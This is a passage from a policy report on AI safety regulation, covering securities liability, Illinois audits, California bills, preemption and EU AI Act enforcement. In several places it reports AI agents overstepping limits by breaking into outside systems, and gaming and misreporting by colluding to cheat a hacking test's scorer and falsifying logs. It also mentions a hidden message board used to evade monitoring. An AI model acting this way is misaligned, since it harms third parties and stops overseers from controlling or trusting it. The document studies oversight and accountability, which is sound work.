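Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. A company that does this must give investors a registration statement, which describes its business and risks. If the statement says something important that is false, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, people who bought shares in the offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and normally they need not have read the statement.

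Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for biological weapons ability before release. It sells 100 million shares at $200 each. A journalist then reveals that it skipped the test on its best-selling model, and the share price falls to $180. The investors could claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. The company could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

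Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated the claims with reasonable care, so they have a strong reason to ask for proof that a developer follows its safety framework before they let it say so. Few outsiders have been better placed to demand this evidence, though they review it in private and on behalf of investors.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has, and American courts have allowed investors to sue over such wording. Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A company in that position might face such a suit if it warned investors only that this "could" happen.

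Once the shares are trading, investors who sue over later statements usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. They have still obtained large settlements over safety claims. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, investors sued over the company's earlier claims about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had reassured investors about the 737 MAX after a fatal crash, even though an internal review had found a safety problem with the plane's software.

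In both cases, the money came after people had died. Investors can claim only for a fall in the share price, so they have no claim if a developer skips a test and the price doesn't fall. A developer can also reduce its liability by telling investors that its safety framework is voluntary and may change at any time. This disclosure is honest, but it makes the framework less useful to everyone else.

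### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

If a company can be sued over what it publishes about safety, its lawyers will advise it to publish less. Nike, for example, declined to publish its next corporate responsibility report after it lost in California's Supreme Court, and it resumed public reporting only in 2005, after the case had settled. Bonta's complaint could have a similar effect on AI developers. Some of his evidence comes from reports in which OpenAI described its own failures, and a competitor with similar problems may conclude that disclosing them would expose it to a lawsuit.

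One way to avoid liability for safety claims is to publish none, and the usual reply is to make publication compulsory. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. SB 53 likewise requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so they can no longer avoid liability by publishing nothing. Nuisance law also helps, because a developer can be liable under it without having published anything.

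Requiring developers to publish safety plans keeps them from staying silent but does little to keep them from being vague. Websites complied with California's privacy law by posting long policies that few people read, often in terms loose enough to permit almost anything. SB 53 permits similarly loose wording, and the threat of a deception suit gives developers more reason to use it. To prevent this, the law would have to specify more of the content, for instance by requiring developers to state which tests they ran, when, and with what results. Such facts are hard to state vaguely, and a court can tell if they are wrong.

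The objection is strongest for incidents. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but the company disclosed its role anyway and was then sued. It would be unwise to excuse a developer from liability just because it reported an incident, but the law can treat a prompt report differently from the conduct it describes. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports an escaped agent, while leaving it liable for any false assurances it gave beforehand.

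## Independent audits and the laws of other American states

Bonta had to subpoena OpenAI to learn how often it had lost control of its agents. An independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer did what it promised in its safety framework, could produce similar evidence every year without waiting for a disaster. An auditor can check the test logs to see whether the tests were run, rather than relying on the documents that developers write and publish under SB 53.

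An audit's value depends on its terms, especially who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad report. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to write such terms into a law on frontier AI. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), described the change as a move from transparency to verification.

### How an Illinois audit will work

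The Illinois law, SB 315, mostly copies California's. It covers the same companies and requires a framework on the same ten subjects. Its main addition is an independent audit. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as one, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Legislators originally planned to start in 2027. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protections for confidential information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

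The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety, but it does not need a state license. The law does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

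The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can impose confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The law does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it.

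The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the law, which requires developers to follow their frameworks, report on new models and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15 and the whistleblower rules are in section 20, so a developer could argue that the audit doesn't have to cover either. Levi and colleagues, however, describe the audit as covering the law's obligations in general.

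The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promises little should find the audit easy to pass. The ban on false statements gives a determined auditor more scope, because it is hard to verify a company's description of a risk without examining the risk itself.

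The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may keep its redactions even if those offices ask for the report. The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore see no more of the report than the public does, unless they use other legal powers to get the full text.

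Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for biological weapons ability, but skips the test on a model it releases in March 2028. In October the auditor finds no record of the test and reports a material deviation, along with the company's explanation and a recommendation. The company publishes the redacted report in January 2029, when the model has been on sale for ten months. It does not have to accept the recommendation or withdraw the model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million if the company has violated the law before. These consequences are mild, but without the audit the attorney general might never have learned about the missing test.

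A developer could also refuse to hire an auditor. If it refused in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and a court counted one violation a year, it would owe at most $7 million.

### New York's RAISE Act and the other states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require audits. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it, whereas California and Illinois gave this work to their emergency agencies. New York's choice may work better because the department already supervises banks and insurers, and so has more experience of checking companies' records.

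| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
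| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Levi and colleagues describe New York's law as covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train and risks to at least 100 people. Those figures match the act as legislators first passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine found the amended version's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to California's.

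A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exclusion for certain tests, so its law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack either.

Only New York and Illinois appear to have followed California with frameworks inspired by SB 53. Ziosi and co-authors named only those two states in November 2026.

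### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

Until 2028, outsiders will mostly depend on developers for access. The review of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of what they can learn from it. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

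Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment from the company, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes. The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back twice because the earlier data had limitations, according to the full report, which a commenter quoted on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation*.

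OpenAI also decided which period the investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that OpenAI had defined the incident's scope as only 7 to 13 July. The investigators probably had some data from the longer period but concentrated on that week. Neither period includes May, so they could not establish what OpenAI should have noticed then.

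They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those would be the first questions to ask when checking whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the report was good but barely addressed the company's organizational failures.

The investigators still learned a lot about the models. Besides the secret message board and the falsified logs, they found that the agents took only four hours to develop a way to cheat on any task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. The agents, running in separate closed environments, then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats. The investigators wrote, in the opening that beSpacific (2026) reposted, that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions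 beyond those they had marked.

Voluntary access gave the public evidence that it would otherwise have had to get from OpenAI or go without, but it revealed much less about the company than about its models. An Illinois auditor would have a stronger position, because a developer could not simply exclude from the audit the safeguards promised in its framework. However, the law does not require a special audit after an incident, so the auditor might arrive months later.

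### California's proposals to put evaluators inside companies

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, legislators introduced two bills that would give the state more control over such checks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would place evaluators inside large developers, and Senator Josh Becker's bill would limit how fast companies build AI that improves itself. Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor of Becker's bill, but *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) lists only two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors of AB 1.

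Under AB 1, the state, not the developer, would assign the evaluators. Developers would have to assess their models before using them internally as well as before releasing them. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include losses of control like those of the summer. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about one.

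The bill would also apply its strictest rules to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test misses.

Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would set two limits on developers, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits". Developers could devote only a limited share of their computing power to AI that builds more capable AI, and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest but did not name them.

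According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, those companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but the categories can overlap. For example, a company that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably could call the work safety research or product development.

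Legislators may change both bills considerably before they vote. Becker said that the cost of independent evaluation was still uncertain.

### Objections to compulsory audits

California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits, but their lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One pitfall is that few people can do the work. When California considered requiring audits in SB 53 in 2025, the draft delayed them to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers also compete to hire the same experts.

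The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase audits in, but a weaker reason to forgo them. Only a handful of companies would need an auditor, and few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. California has started by regulating the auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must open by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not check compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, neither of which adds an audit requirement to SB 53.

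Auditors may also go easy on the client who pays them, and pollution auditing provides unusually good evidence of this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists described an experiment there in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

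Illinois has adopted something close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Its ban on paying for a particular result helps, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. AB 1 would deal with this better by having the state assign evaluators, though they could still grow too close to the people they work beside every day. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants stay at one site.

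Companies also worry that outsiders could leak secrets or give thieves another route to a model's files. Most audits would not require access to those files, since auditors can usually tell from test results, logs and internal messages whether a company kept a promise. They can read these records on the company's computers, much as the METR team worked on OpenAI's premises. But a company could use security as an excuse to restrict auditors too tightly. Investigators who could not take notes, for example, would struggle to write a 91-page report. Illinois has not appointed anyone to settle disputes over excessive restrictions.

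The objection that audits become box-ticking is harder to answer. An auditor who visited OpenAI in May 2026 could have confirmed that it used the closed environments its framework promised, and the models would have escaped anyway. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 also does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. The Illinois law has the same gap, so a developer could pass its audit while leaving a known danger in place, as long as its framework did not promise to fix it.

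Even a box-ticking audit would catch a skipped test or a missing report. Audits would catch bad judgment only if the law set minimum standards for safeguards and allowed auditors to test those safeguards. That would make audits slower and more expensive, and auditors would sometimes be wrong.

### The threat of federal preemption

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's auditor laws because they would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing. The federal government could end the patchwork by preempting state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

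Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered onerous, and asked advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

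An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the order despite the administration's strong opposition, and in December 2026 Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53. The order can still deter legislators who don't want their state to lose federal money or have to defend a lawsuit.

The government would face difficulties in court. It could argue that a state law interferes with commerce in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. An argument based on free speech may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content, finding that it probably compelled speech unconstitutionally. An AI developer could make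 a similar argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. That argument would be weaker against a duty to show records to an auditor than against a duty to publish the auditor's report.

Illinois's emergency agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's rules. The federal standard must be at least roughly equivalent to those rules, and it must require independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard violates Illinois law, so the state could enforce even guidance that was voluntary at the federal level.

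A federal standard modeled on SB 53 would not meet Illinois's conditions because it would lack audits. The federal self-regulatory framework of autumn 2026 would have to meet the same conditions, and it cannot displace state laws unless Congress gives it that power. But if Congress passes a preemption law, Illinois cannot insist on its conditions.

The November 2026 elections made a simple ban on state AI laws less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, though a new law would normally still need Trump's signature. A bargain that sets national safety requirements and gives companies relief from state ones seems more plausible. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, and Newsom has also called for robust national rules.

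Such a bargain could strengthen or weaken accountability. If Congress set a minimum and let states go further, Illinois could keep its audits. If it made something like SB 53 the maximum, developers in every state would have to publish safety plans, but Illinois would lose its audits before the first one began. Congress would also have to decide whether to override older state laws that apply to all businesses. A ban on only AI-specific laws would not affect Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, but a broader ban could end it.

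## How the EU Code of Practice works and what it has changed

American developers that sell in Europe must follow the EU AI Act, whatever Congress decides about state laws. Its rules for general-purpose models cover any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act states these duties in a few broad sentences, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can fulfil them.

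### A voluntary code for a binding law

Since 2 August 2025, every company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company has four more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

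The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less. The full European duties may therefore still have applied to the Claude models that were below California's threshold in 2026.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. CSET therefore overstates the Code's protection when it writes that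 signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. To fine a company that breaks the Code, the Commission would have to show that the company had also broken the Act.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a non-signatory compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

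### Following one model through the safety chapter

Suppose a developer tells the Commission on 1 September that a model it is training will cross the threshold, and plans to release the model on 1 March. Under the safety chapter, the developer must approve a safety framework by 29 September, four weeks after the notice. It must then give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

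For each main risk, the framework must set measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. Unlike SB 53, the Code also requires the developer to estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing ones.

The developer then looks for risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gathers outside evidence such as incident databases, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Lighter tests continue throughout the model's life, but the full assessment must be complete before release.

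The developer may continue developing a model, use it internally or sell it only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. Suppose its tier for biological weapons starts at a score of 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The model scores 55, but better prompting has raised the scores of earlier models by ten points. With a ten-point margin, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, and a developer that chose three points would conclude that the model had not reached the tier.

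Outside evaluators must also assess the model unless the developer has already shown it to be as safe as a comparable one, or cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first exception spares developers from commissioning a new review for every small update. The second could weaken the rule considerably while evaluators are scarce, although a developer that relies on either exception must justify it to the AI Office.

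The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by 1 March. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning invalid. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report on release and wait up to 15 business days for the full report.

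After the release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and in all but exceptional cases it can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. This is one of the chapter's more unusual provisions, because the developer cannot limit outside testing to evaluators who agree not to publish.

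The developer has to update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace it. It must update the report sooner if something undermines its case for safety, and a near miss can be enough. Once a year it has to review whether it followed its own framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them. If it changes the framework, it must log how and why.

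After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

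Most of this evidence goes only to the AI Office.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text, except for redactions that national security law requires | A summary on the same condition |
| Test results | All relevant results, with samples | A high-level description |
| Incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
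| Records of important risk decisions | On request | No |

The condition on publication lets developers argue that no summary is necessary, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from any summary they publish. SB 53 is stricter here because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and reports.

Mistral AI signed the Code but had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded the company in July 2026. It may have sent one to the AI Office, or it may not have needed one because none of its models counted as posing systemic risk. Outsiders can't tell which, so a poor grade for published documents is weak evidence that a European developer is ignoring the Code.

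### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list has changed since the first signatures, mostly among smaller companies. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

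xAI signed only the safety chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had still not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either as of January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a mirrored Wikipedia article.

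### Powers that began in August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) described that year as a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office.

The AI Office still prefers to begin by discussing its concerns with a company informally, in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If that fails, it can demand documents, test the model, and require the company to fix a violation or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

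*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials will use these powers. They can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and as much access as the developer's employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the officials are testing. They can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. METR's team, by contrast, could examine the Hugging Face attack only within limits OpenAI agreed to.

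The regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens a formal case. It can keep a model off the market while it investigates if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge the final decision in the EU's courts.

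The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the 3 percent maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. A fine that large could outweigh the profit from releasing a model a week early, which SB 53's fine often would not. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct, so the fine for a first offence would probably be far below the maximum.

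### The first four months of enforcement

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack 12 days before the powers began. Soares reported on 30 July that a European association of small technology companies had complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence". The next day, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was also expanding the AI Office.

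On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

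The office then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

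In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No public record shows that the Commission has compelled access to a model, ordered a corrective measure or fined anyone under these rules.

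The EU also amended the Act in 2026, mainly to simplify it and give companies longer to prepare for its separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

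### Whether the Act covers an escape during a test

The Code's reporting duty fits the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53's does. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, names cyberattacks as an example, and doesn't require that anyone be hurt. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. If so, European officials learned of the attack from OpenAI, whereas California's law did not require the company to tell anyone.

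A fine would be harder to justify because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes, which lawyers have doubted.

Stanciuc reports that the Commission might answer that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this some support, because its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. A narrower argument may work better against OpenAI. Its test included GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on sale in Europe, an exemption for work before release fits it poorly. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions,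 though OpenAI would reply that it never intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

OpenAI could also object that the attack happened weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would then have to rely on conduct that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate security or an uncorrected risk assessment.

### Evidence of changed conduct

The clearest sign of the Code's influence is in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers political and social manipulation, a risk that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out. The Code is the likely cause, because it makes manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it. OpenAI also sorted dangers into "tiers", the Code's term. The change in substance is modest because OpenAI promises little in the Frontier Governance Framework, though the AI Office may have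 received more detail.

Other changes are harder to attribute to the Code. xAI published its finished framework within weeks of signing the safety chapter, but that framework was already overdue. Meta refused to sign, yet it was among the five developers that published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. This suggests that signing mattered less than the prospect of enforceable law in the EU or the US. Developers can also use one document for both sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on sources that include SB 53.

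The European duties began five months before SB 53 took effect, which makes it a little easier to tell their effects apart. But companies that made changes in the autumn of 2025 could already anticipate California's law.

The prospect of enforcement may also have helped officials get access to models. Before August 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, and Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, which had raised concerns about hacking. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed", access to Mythos once its powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. It did so before the Commission could compel access, but it also had reasons to help Europe defend itself against hackers.

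Some duties had little effect during the year without enforcement. In January 2026, leading commercial developers were still describing their training data in broad terms, without naming specific sources, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. This was one of the few duties whose results anyone could check, so it is a discouraging sign about the duties that nobody outside the AI Office can check.

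No developer has publicly attributed a delayed or withheld European release to the Code's safety chapter. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, but the Code did not yet exist and the dispute was mainly about data protection. A developer may have postponed a release after an assessment under the Code without announcing it, and the Model Reports that would reveal this are confidential.

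### Staffing, secrecy and self-assessment

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team. The compliance team has about one official for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right, and it would make the small staff less of an obstacle, particularly as the office can hire outside experts. But OpenAI and Anthropic can assign far more engineers and lawyers to a single case than the office can.

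Officials may also hesitate for political reasons. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Touzet expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

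Developers can give the AI Office more detail because their reports to it are confidential. A developer would be reckless to publish its security arrangements or a full account of how its model helps with biological weapons, and it will probably tell officials more if competitors cannot read what it says. But confidentiality means the public has to trust the office as well as the developer. If officials accept a weak Model Report, no scorecard will show it. The office could reduce this problem by publishing how many incident reports it receives and how often it sends back a Model Report, neither of which would reveal a trade secret.

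The developer also still decides how much risk is acceptable, which critics of voluntary frameworks have complained about for years. The Code only partly addresses this complaint. A signatory must set measurable risk tiers, justify them in writing and send the justification to officials who can test the model themselves. The Code also recommends that the executive who monitors risk not run research or products. These measures make a careless judgment easier to challenge, but the Code sets no common limit on risk, so the AI Office has to show that a particular company's judgment was inadequate, even though the company knows its model better than the office does.

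Companies, by contrast, complain that the rules already require too much. Meta's objection that the Code exceeds the Act has some force, since random samples and six-monthly updates do not appear in the Act. But Meta can propose another way to comply. The Code also lets developers combine reports on related models, reuse assessments that are still valid, and skip some work for models no more dangerous than existing ones. Small companies can provide less detail. The burden falls mainly on a few very large developers, most of which already run many of these tests and must now provide similar documents to California.

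## What developers did when keeping the plan became costly

Sooner or later, a developer finds that following its safety plan would delay a model or make it more expensive. It can accept the delay or expense, reinterpret the promise, or rewrite it. OpenAI reinterpreted its framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Since the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted some delay and expense for safety, and rewritten promises that might have caused more delay or expense.

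### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which it called ASL-3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could do this. But since October 2024 the policy had required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic could no longer show this for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards.

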